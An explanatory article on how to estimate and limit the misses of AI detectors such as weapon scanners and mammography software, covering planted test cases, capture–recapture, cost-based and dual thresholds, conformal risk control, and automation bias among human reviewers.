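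Missing outcomes can also make negative reports look less reliable than they are. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reports that AI studies of thyroid lumps usually confirm diagnoses using lumps that surgeons have removed. Harmless lumps that nobody operates on are left out of the data, which can lower a test's measured negative predictive value (NPV).

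The detector may also have changed by the time the outcomes arrive. Chen and colleagues describe an update to a tuberculosis program that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61, so a miss rate measured on the old version would be little help in estimating the new version's miss rate at the same threshold. And a danger that never does harm, such as an unused knife, may produce no outcome to count.

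### Planting test cases

A tester can put known dangers in front of the detector and count how many it misses. At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. In the procedure described in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), a screener who does not respond within a set time gets a message saying that they missed a projected image. Screeners also get a message when they catch a projected image, or when they report a threat in a bag to which the machine added nothing.

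Software engineers have a similar method called error seeding. Suppose an engineer hides 100 bugs in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 80 of them along with 40 genuine bugs. If genuine bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, those 40 are 80% of the genuine bugs, so the program had 50 and ten remain. Organisers of bug-finding competitions also plant flaws.

To test the device that made 90 real catches, a tester plants 50 weapons, and the device finds 45. Its sensitivity is therefore 90%, so the 90 real catches should be 90% of the real weapons. That puts the total at 100 and the misses at ten. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 78% to 97%, which corresponds to about 3 to 25 misses. The method's main advantage is that even when real weapons are rare, the tester can narrow this interval by planting more instead of waiting for real ones to appear.

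All of this depends on the planted dangers being as hard to find as the real ones, but they may be easier. The tester can plant only dangers that somebody has thought of, and will tend to choose typical ones. An image pasted into another may leave visible edges. Stock images may show weapons that nobody tried to hide, and an AI detector may have trained on pictures from the same library.

If the device finds 90% of planted weapons but only 75% of real ones, its 90 catches come from 120 real weapons, so it missed 30 rather than the 10 implied by the rate for planted weapons. Planting another thousand easy-to-find weapons would make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it.

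The US Federal Aviation Administration planned an experiment on this problem, to compare how well screeners detect projected threats and real ones (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*). Such a comparison is the best safeguard, but it needs real threats, and the ones a laboratory can obtain are again those that somebody already knows about.

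Planting also changes the behaviour it measures when the screeners are human. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and planted images make threats appear more often. Airports use them partly to keep screeners alert. But the measured sensitivity then applies to screeners who expect a test, and it may be too high for a checkpoint that doesn't plant images. A program that scores each image separately does not have this problem.

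### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for detectors, as long as two of them examine the same cases and someone confirms what they find.

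Suppose detector A finds 60 dangers and detector B finds 50, and that 40 of these are the same. A found 40 of B's 50, so its sensitivity appears to be 80%. If A's 60 dangers are 80% of the total, there are 75:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different dangers, so both missed the same five. This gives a count of the misses without anyone checking any case that both detectors passed.

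When nobody checks the negatives, the formula has to assume that the dangers B finds are no easier for A to find than the ones B misses. Suppose there are another 25 dangers that neither detector can find. A still finds 60, B still finds 50, and both still find the same 40, so the formula still estimates 75 dangers with five missed. There are actually 100, with 30 missed, and the user can't tell this from the three counts.

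The estimated total can be too low even when two detectors share only some of their blind spots. If both do well on easy cases and badly on hard ones, their finds will overlap more than they would by chance. The overlap is the formula's denominator, so a larger overlap lowers the estimate. In the Alicante study, if the program and the radiologist found the same seven of the 29 chest masses, the formula gives 7 × 7 / 7 = 7 masses in total and no misses, although both missed 22.

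The formula can also greatly overestimate the number of misses if A and B have few finds in common because A specialises in guns and B in knives. In practice, underestimates from shared blind spots are more likely, especially when two AI systems have learned from similar data.

With several detectors, or several passes through the same material, a more refined formula by the statistician Anne Chao can estimate the number of unseen items from those found exactly once and exactly twice. It squares the number found once and divides by twice the number found twice, so if 20 items turned up once and 10 turned up twice, about 20 remain unseen. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tested two versions in simulated document reviews, where the estimate is used to decide when enough has been found to stop. A cautious rule based on the 95% confidence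 interval found about as many of the relevant documents as earlier methods while saving work. Chao's formula handles items that differ in difficulty better than simpler formulas do, but it tends to give a minimum, and an item that no detector could ever find affects neither count.

### Very rare dangers

All these methods get weaker as the danger gets rarer. Suppose 10 million bags contain ten weapons, and the device, with its usual 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, catches nine and misses one. It passes about 9 million bags. To show that it caught at least half of the weapons, an auditor would have to show that it missed no more than nine, or one in every million bags it passed. By the rule of three, that takes checking about 3 million passed bags and finding no weapons.

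Grossman and Cormack make the same point with cancer diagnoses in Canada, which average about 617 a day. If a pollster asked 2,400 Canadians whether they had been diagnosed that day, probably none would say yes, and the pollster could conclude only that the day's total was below about 57,000. Grossman and Cormack say sampling cannot give a reasonable estimate of very small percentages.

Comparing two detectors does not solve this problem. If A finds three weapons and B finds two, with one in common, the formula for estimating the total from their overlap gives six weapons, two of them missed by both. If they have two in common, it gives three weapons and no misses. The overlap differs by only one bag between these cases, and with no overlap the formula gives no answer. Following up outcomes doesn't help either, since one missed weapon in 10 million bags may never be used, and people would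 expect a year without an incident whether or not a weapon was missed.

Planting cases is the only way a tester can still get many of them. But the rarer the real danger, the fewer real examples there are to copy, and the harder it is to check whether the planted cases resemble them. For a kind of attack that has never happened, nobody can make the comparison that the aviation researchers planned.

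Grossman and Cormack suggest supplementing the random sample with a targeted search of the rejected documents for the kinds the software is most likely to have missed, much as an accountant inspects the most suspicious transactions. When misses are rare, a targeted search is far more likely than random sampling to find one. However, it cannot be used to estimate the miss rate, because the searcher chose where to look, and it works only if the searcher can guess what a missed document would look like.

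## Where should the threshold be set when a miss costs more than a false alarm?

Someone who knows how many dangers a detector misses still has to decide how many misses to accept. That depends on how many needless searches are worth making to stop one gun, which error counts can't show. Once someone chooses that number, a short calculation gives the best threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose a guard thinks there is a probability *p* that a bag contains a weapon. Searching a harmless bag has a cost, C(false alarm), and letting a weapon through has another, C(miss). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

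- searching the bag: (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)
- letting it through: *p* × C(miss)

Searching is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the guard should search a bag even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

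At a prevalence of 1%, with the device that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the chance of a weapon is 8.3% after an alarm and 0.11% after a negative report. If the threshold for searching is 1%, the guard should search a bag that sets off the alarm and pass one that doesn't. But for the bag that the guard already suspected, a negative report lowers the chance only from 30% to 4.5%, so the guard should search it anyway.

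If a needless search costs 1 and a miss costs 99, following the device over the 10,000 bags costs 990 for the false alarms and 990 for the ten misses, or 1,980 in total. Searching every bag would cost 9,900, and so would searching none.

The device can change what the guard does with an ordinary bag only if a miss is between 11 and 891 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the guard should ignore even the alarms, because there are 11 false ones for every real one. Above it, the guard should search every bag, including those the device has passed.

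### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs a probability, and many detectors produce a score that only looks like one. A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that score 20%, about 20% are dangerous. The breast cancer program Mirai gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. In the collection that Bernstein and colleagues studied, 14,543 mammograms scored between 0.15 and 0.25, and only 93 of those women, or 0.64%, had cancer diagnosed within a year. Reading a score of 0.20 as a 20% chance of cancer would overstate the risk about thirtyfold. A hospital that wanted a 1% threshold and set it at a score of 0.01 would rule out no mammograms. The scores at which about 1% of women had cancer were around one third.

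The scores from Omnilert's gun detector may also be poorly calibrated. According to the lawsuit over the false alarm at Kenwood High School, which Matthews describes, the software put the probability that the student with the Doritos had a firearm at 90%. Yet fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the county's schools over two years required a call to the police. Some of those alerts showed replica weapons, and others may have scored much lower than 90%, but if many scored about 90%, the scores were far from calibrated.

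People must also agree on how much harm each kind of error does, and this is harder when the person who sets the threshold does not suffer that harm. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, gives the students' account of what followed the Kenwood alarm. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the four boys onto their knees and searched them. One officer then thanked them for not running away. A month later, the grandfather of the boy with the Doritos told The Baltimore Banner that the boy was in therapy.

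A company that sells a detector might count a false alarm as a risk to its contract, while a school might count it as two minutes of staff time. For these boys, it was an encounter they feared could kill them. Students are also the people most likely to be shot if the software misses a gun, so even they could reasonably disagree about the ratio. The formula gives a different threshold for each of these views but no way to choose between them.

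The cost of a miss should include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that gun detection software has almost no chance of stopping a school shooting, since attackers usually keep the weapon hidden until just before they use it. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. If an alarm would prevent the harm in only one case in ten, the effective cost of a miss falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Marlow and Fraser could therefore want very different thresholds even if they agreed about how terrible a shooting is.

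Finally, the formula gives every false alarm the same weight. At a school entrance, the fiftieth false alarm of the morning may do much more harm than the first, because a queue has formed and the staff have stopped taking alarms seriously.

### Schools that tried to turn the sensitivity up

Evolv, whose scanners missed the knife in Utica, advertised that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024, the FTC accused the company of making false claims. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that more sensitive settings brought false positive rates as high as Utica's 50%. Some setting might achieve one of the two advertised results, but the complaint alleged that no setting achieved both.

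In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting intended to find more knives. The company said the setting would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. According to the FTC's complaint, this made the scanners more like the cheaper metal detectors they were supposed to improve on. The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, including their false alarm rates, and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

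In New York City's subway trial of Evolv's scanners, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns, according to the digital rights group EFF. That is about ten false alarms for each knife. If the aim was to find knives, the trial was worthwhile only if letting a knife through is at least about ten times as bad as stopping a harmless passenger, even before counting the cost of the machines. The figures do not include weapons the scanners missed, so they cannot show whether a different setting would have been better.

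TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School disabled a detector it had been testing after the system kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The system, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was "not near" that. CurvePoint's chief executive said that Hempfield was a test site and that the company does not yet support operational use.

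Even the hoped-for 95% might have been unworkable. If that rate applied to students without weapons, there would have been 50 false alarms for every 1,000 of them each morning. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but probably also caused more weapons to be missed. The school kept the walk-through detector it already had.

### Misses that a lower threshold cannot fix

Whether a lower threshold would have caught the gun in the Nashville shooting depends on why the software missed it, and the school district and Omnilert give different reasons. The district told WPLN News that the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told the station in a statement that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including just one in the cafeteria, where the shooting took place. The company said that camera was pointing at another part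 of the room.

If the district is right, the gun may have appeared in the picture as a small, unclear shape that scored below the threshold. A lower threshold might then have produced an alert, but also many more about distant phones and umbrellas. If Omnilert is right, the software never had a picture of the gun to score, so no threshold would have helped. The injured student's lawsuit names limits of both kinds, including camera placement, distance and lighting.

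Suppose a school's cameras capture 60% of the guns drawn there, and the software detects 90% of those. The system's overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Lowering the threshold until the software flags every gun in view raises sensitivity only to 60%, however many false alarms the school accepts. Keeping the old threshold but covering more of the building, so that 80% of guns are in view, raises sensitivity to 72%.

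After the shooting, the Nashville district put Omnilert on more cameras and installed Evolv's scanners, which can detect objects hidden under clothes, in all its middle and high schools.

When a detector misses a gun, running the saved footage through it again can help distinguish the two kinds of miss. If the gun is visible and scores just below the threshold, the threshold may be too high. If the gun is nowhere in the footage, the school needs another camera or another type of detector.

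### Two thresholds

A detector can have two thresholds instead of one. It rules out cases that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and refers the rest to a person.

The cost rule extends to this design. Suppose that asking a trained person to review an image costs 1, sending armed police to a harmless student costs 100, and missing a gun costs 9,900. If the only options are calling the police and doing nothing, the threshold is 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%. Let *p* be the probability that the student has a gun. If the reviewer always judges correctly, asking for a review is better than doing nothing when *p* × 9,900 is more than 1, and better than calling the police at once when (1 − *p*) × 100 is more than 1.

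| Probability of a gun | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.01% | Do nothing |
| About 0.01% to 99% | Ask a person to look |
| Above 99% | Call the police at once |

Because a review costs so little, the single threshold of 1% has split into two, with a very wide band between them. The band narrows as reviews get more expensive, and at a cost of 99 per review it disappears and both thresholds are back at 1%.

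The upper threshold also depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. If reviewers miss one gun in ten but never mistake a harmless object for a gun, a review costs 1 + 0.1 × 9,900 × *p*, and calling the police at once becomes cheaper when *p* is above about 9%. The lower threshold hardly changes.

Baltimore County used a version of this design, and the review worked at Kenwood, where safety officials cancelled the alert. But the Banner reports that 15 people had received it, and Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) explained that staff outside the review team get alerts only "for awareness purposes". The principal, who was one of those staff, enlarged the image on a phone, overlooked the cancellation and passed the alert on. A low threshold for review is reasonable only if an unconfirmed alert cannot lead to the response meant for a confirmed one.

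### Choosing a rule-out threshold for mammograms

In screening programmes, AI systems used to rule out disease often have only the lower threshold. The AI clears the cases that score below it, and radiologists read the rest. Bernstein and colleagues simulated this on their 114,229 mammograms at a range of thresholds, showing how much reading each would save and how many cancers it would miss.

| Rule out scores up to | Mammograms ruled out | Cancers among them | Of these, cancers in women whom radiologists had recalled |
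|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 |

The last column shows how many more cancers would be missed with rule-out. Radiologists had not recalled the other women, so their cancers went undetected at screening even without AI.

Each step down the table saves fewer readings per extra cancer missed. Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 saves about 1,070 readings per extra miss, going from 0.05 to 0.10 saves about 510, and going from 0.10 to 0.20 saves about 320. A hospital that considers one missed cancer as bad as 1,000 extra readings should therefore choose 0.05 from this table. Because these figures come from counted outcomes, the hospital needs reliable follow-up but not calibrated scores.

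Rule-out would have saved follow-up tests as well as readings. Of the 85,220 mammograms below the highest threshold, 5,803 were from women whom radiologists had recalled for further tests and who turned out not to have cancer. Rule-out would have spared about 41 such women those tests for each additional cancer missed.

Bernstein and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the threshold. One, Youden's J, picks the score at which the sum of sensitivity and specificity is largest, here 0.20. They call this threshold mathematically optimal, but it minimises total harm only for someone who considers a missed cancer about 131 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. That ratio is the number of women without cancer for each woman with cancer in this collection. If cancer were half as common, the ratio would about double, even though the disease would be no more harmful to the women who had it.

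Their other method is to find the threshold at which rule-out adds no misses overall. With fewer mammograms to read and a higher share of cancers among them, radiologists might find some cancers they would otherwise have missed. At a threshold of 0.05, rule-out adds 30 misses, but the mammograms left for the radiologists include 129 cancers that they originally missed. If they now found 30% of those, they would catch about 39 more cancers, which would more than offset the 30 added misses. They would break even at 23%. If they found only 10%, rule-out would still add about 17 misses.

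The 30% is an assumption, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that the true figure is unknown. At a threshold of 0.20, only 66 of the cancers that radiologists originally missed remain among the cases they would still read. Even if they found all 66, there would be 75 more misses than before.

Bernstein and colleagues prefer this approach to assigning a value to every outcome, because such values are hard to define and justify. That is a fair objection to the cost rule, but their approach also involves a value judgement. It accepts additional missed cancers because it treats one woman's missed cancer as cancelled out by another woman's detected one. Some people would object to that exchange, especially if the women who lose out belonged to a recognisable group, such as those with a type of tumour that the program scores poorly.

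### When a more cautious threshold recovers little

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, tested a similar rule-out design on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, taken at a hospital in Seoul. The software looked for diabetic retinopathy (damage caused by diabetes), age-related macular degeneration (AMD), and blocked veins in the retina. It was made by VUNO, a company that employs some of the team. Three specialists had each read every photograph. The team simulated what would have happened if the specialists had seen only the photographs the software flagged, and judged each specialist against the cases on which the other two agreed.

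The software would have cut the number of photographs to read by about 85% to 92%, depending on the disease. Sensitivity for blocked veins stayed at 98.1%. For diabetic retinopathy, it fell from 91.7% to 88.4%, and for AMD from 85.7% to 84.5%.

The team then tried lower thresholds, which send more photographs to the specialists. VUNO's original thresholds were set to reach 99% sensitivity, and the lower ones 99.5%. For diabetic retinopathy, the change reduced the loss of sensitivity from about three percentage points to about one, while the share of photographs that needed a specialist rose only from 7–8% to 8–9%. For AMD, that share rose from 14–17% to 18–22%, and sensitivity barely improved.

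Park and colleagues examined 12 missed images, which the software had cleared of all three diseases, and found that seven were labelled AMD. Three of those seven showed a type of damage linked to severe short-sightedness, and others had scarring or overlapping conditions. The specialists had no "other abnormality" option, so they may have put some eyes in the closest available category. The software had learned the typical signs of AMD and probably gave such eyes scores too low for a slightly lower threshold to catch. These eyes were in the picture, whereas Omnilert says the Nashville gun was not, but the remedy is similar: the program needs to look for more kinds of damage.

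Park and colleagues suggest having specialists read borderline negatives, which would amount to a middle band. This would probably help with diabetic retinopathy, where many missed cases seem to lie just below the threshold, but it would help much less with AMD if the missed eyes score far below the threshold. The results may also be too favourable for all three diseases, since the analysis leaves out cases on which the two reference specialists disagreed, up to 11.6% of the photographs for AMD.

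### Guaranteeing a miss rate

VUNO's thresholds were meant to miss 1% of cases, but the fall in sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy means that the software missed at least 3.3% of those cases in Seoul. A threshold that meets a target on one set of cases can fail to meet it on the next, partly by chance. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, allows for chance and gives a guarantee about the average miss rate.

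To use it, a tester collects *n* cases that are known to be dangerous and runs the detector on them. For any threshold, the tester counts the number *k* that score below it, which are the misses. The tester then chooses the highest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the target miss rate

The added 1 counts the next dangerous case as a possible miss. Suppose the tester has 99 images of guns and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them, so that the detector misses none. If the next gun comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so there is a 1 in 100 chance that it scores lowest and the detector misses it. With 499 images, the tester can allow four misses and still guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, since 5/500 is 1%. With only 50 images, the best guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, unless the detector raises an alarm on everything.

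The calculation works for any detector, even one whose scores are not calibrated. But the next case must be like the test cases, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. A new camera, a different group of patients or an attacker who has learned to hide a gun can break this condition. If the tester used planted weapons, the guarantee applies to weapons like those.

The 1% is also an average over all the sets of test cases the tester could have drawn. With 99 guns and no misses, about one such set in seven would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 2%, and about one in twenty would give a rate above 3%. A tester who wants a limit that holds for 95% of such sets can therefore claim only about 3%, which matches the rule of three. Stricter versions of the method provide limits of this kind, but they require more test cases or a lower threshold.

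An average can also hide a group the detector handles badly. Suppose 95% of weapons are pistols, of which the detector misses 0.5%, and 5% are knives, of which it misses 10.5%. The overall miss rate is 1%, as promised, but that figure would badly mislead someone who wants to know about knives. The tester can set a separate threshold for each group, provided there are enough examples of each and the detector can identify which group a new case belongs to.

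The method puts no limit on false alarms, so a weak detector may have to flag nearly everything to meet its target. It also cannot account for dangers that are missing from the test set because nobody ever found them, or for those that never reach the detector. A school could have a valid guarantee that its software misses, on average, at most 1% of the guns that appear on camera, but that guarantee would not cover a gun drawn in a part of the cafeteria that no camera films.

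## Do people look less carefully after an AI reports nothing?

When a hospital uses AI to assist its radiologists, a radiologist still reads the scans on which the software found nothing. Suppose the software misses ten cancers, and a radiologist working without it would find seven of them. Three would then go undetected. But if the radiologist looks less carefully because the software found nothing, and so finds only four, six would go undetected, even though neither the software nor the radiologist's training is any worse.

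### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking less when relying on an automated system for warnings. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research.

Relying on an automated system can lead to errors of omission, such as a guard passing a bag with a gun in it because the scanner raised no alarm, and errors of commission, such as a doctor taking a harmless blood vessel for an aneurysm because the software marked it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* suggests that experience can protect people from errors of commission. Inexperienced readers rated harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI,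 but in only 7 of 30 when the software had falsely marked something. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

Omissions have more to do with attention. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A radiologist with a long queue must spend less time on some scans to spend more on difficult ones, and a scan that the software has passed is an obvious place to save time. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues add in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) that people under a heavy workload often consciously decide to rely on automation they know is imperfect.

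### Compliance and reliance

Looking less carefully after an AI reports nothing can be reasonable. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm. Reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting "as long as no alert is issued", as Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define it in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*.

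In theory, a guard's compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are correct, and the guard's reliance on the share of negative reports that are correct (the NPV). For the device that examined 10,000 cases, only 8.3% of the alarms were correct, but 99.89% of the negative reports were. A guard who knew this would have good reason to relax when the device reported nothing. But the guard's employer may be counting on the guard to find the ten weapons that the device missed.

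Drnec and colleagues report that people who see a system fail to raise alarms check on it more often, while people who get many false alarms verify each one before they act. So misses reduce reliance (trusting the system when it raises no alarm), and false alarms reduce compliance (acting on its alarms). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) took up whether the two are separate in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In experiments they published a year later, misses reduced only reliance but false alarms reduced both, so the two are not fully separate. A guard who has seen a scanner repeatedly flag umbrellas may reasonably conclude that it works poorly and also stop trusting it when it flags nothing.

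False alarms can be useful. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which drivers did better with warnings that included false alarms than with perfect warnings, because those who ignored the unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

However, people can adjust only to the errors they discover, and they discover misses far less often than false alarms. They therefore learn quickly from everyday experience to doubt alarms, but that experience does little to correct their trust in reports that nothing was found.

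### Rare targets are easy to miss anyway

Even without AI, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of breast cancers are missed at first screening, and research attributing this partly to rarity. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting one.

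Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists who did not know this proportion read all the mammograms without AI, then read them again with AI six weeks later.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
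|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Half-cancer list, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually sensed how common cancer was in this list and unintentionally started to flag more. Other radiologists had done the original reading, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. Still, sensitivity was 20 percentage points higher on the same images, a large gain, and it came with many more false alarms.

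A good detector makes this problem worse for whoever checks its negatives, because it has already removed most of the dangerous items. In the example of the 10,000 bags, one bag in 100 contains a weapon, but only one in 892 of the bags the device passes contains one. Even a guard who ignores the device's result would probably miss a larger share of the weapons when searching only the passed bags than when searching all of them.

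### Fourteen cancers that the software missed

In July 2026, *Radiology* published an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham that examined what happens when a person checks a false negative from an AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

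The team chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and correctly marked it in 26. Of the 20 women without cancer, it raised false alarms about 14 and correctly cleared six.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, 14 false alarms | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |

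The typical reader reported between five and six of the 14 cancers (39%) with the software, four or five fewer than the ten (71%) they would have been expected to report without it.

The readers made about 6% fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second on the missed cancers. Fixations also became slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but the sources disagree on which cases this applies to. Taib and colleagues report it for the false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the team attributes the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" where the software failed to mark the right area.

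A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have skipped the spot where the tumour was, which would barely change the average over the whole reading. Or they may have looked at the tumour and decided it was nothing.

The false alarms suggest that the software changed readers' decisions as well as how carefully they searched the images. If readers had just followed the software, they would have recalled more of the healthy women whose images it had marked, but they recalled fewer. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them. The software therefore seems to have made readers more reluctant to recall anyone, which was good for the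 healthy women but bad for those whose cancers it had missed.

The Swedish readers changed in the same direction. With AI they recalled fewer healthy women, but they also missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed. Their average reading time fell from 21 seconds per mammogram to 13, though some of that may be because they had seen the images before.

The figure of 32 percentage points can't be assumed to hold in ordinary screening. It rests on ten readers and 14 cancers. Two thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with well under 1% in a screening programme, and the software was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases. It is unclear whether these conditions made the effect larger or smaller. Readers who notice many errors should trust the software less, and frequent cancers should keep them alert, so the effect could be larger in practice. It could also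 be smaller, because no patient's health depended on these readings and the readers had little experience with AI. All of them also read without AI first, so anything else that changed in the six weeks is counted as an effect of the software.

### False reassurance in other experiments

Most earlier studies mixed false reassurance with false alarms. In the best-known one, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

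Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. Accurate estimates improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the estimate was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even if the notes beside it did not support it. The estimate appeared as a solid red bar, which researcher Mike Rayo said "swept everything else away".

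A short red bar is falsely reassuring when a patient's condition is worsening. The experiment suggests that showing the evidence beside the bar does little to counter that reassurance. However, the published summary combines these cases with false alarms, so it does not show which kind of error did more harm.

Patterson and Kunar tested the wording of the reassurance. They ran four experiments with a total of 152 people, recruited through a university panel, none of whom were trained to read mammograms. Each person looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had pasted in. A computer message was correct for two thirds of the images and did not flag ten of the 30 cancers.

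| Experiment | Message when the computer suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when only images with suspected cancers did. The gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider. Overall, people missed the fewest cancers in Experiment 1, and the false alarm rate was nearly the same across the four experiments.

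Patterson and Kunar also measured separately how well people could tell cancer from healthy tissue and how much evidence they wanted before saying "cancer". When the computer had not flagged an image, people wanted considerably more evidence, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change significantly overall. This fits the reluctance to recall women in the mammogram studies.

In Experiment 2, people missed more of the cancers that the computer had flagged than of those it had not, and Patterson and Kunar cannot explain why. The experiments also had no group that worked without messages, so they can rank the four designs but can't show whether any of them is better than having no computer.

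People may be better at correcting an AI's false alarms than its misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 misses (38%). A missed cancer may simply be hard to see, so trust need not explain the difference. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, which is evidence against blind trust in machines, but most of that extra scrutiny went to the AI's false alarms.

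### How AI support can still improve detection

In other studies, AI support helped or at least did no harm. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) reports an experiment by Jesse Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change with AI, but a measure of accuracy across all possible thresholds rose by 4%. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. Sánchez also cites a large Swedish screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection.

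These results are compatible with the Nottingham study, because the software marks most cancers correctly and readers may gain more sensitivity on those cancers than they lose on those it misses. Suppose they lose 32 percentage points on the missed cancers. If the software misses 14% of cancers, as the program in the Korean study did, readers lose about 4.5 points over all cancers. They make up for this if they gain a little over 5 points on the other 86%. In the Nottingham test set, where the software missed 35% of the cancers, they would have to gain about 17 points on the other 65%.

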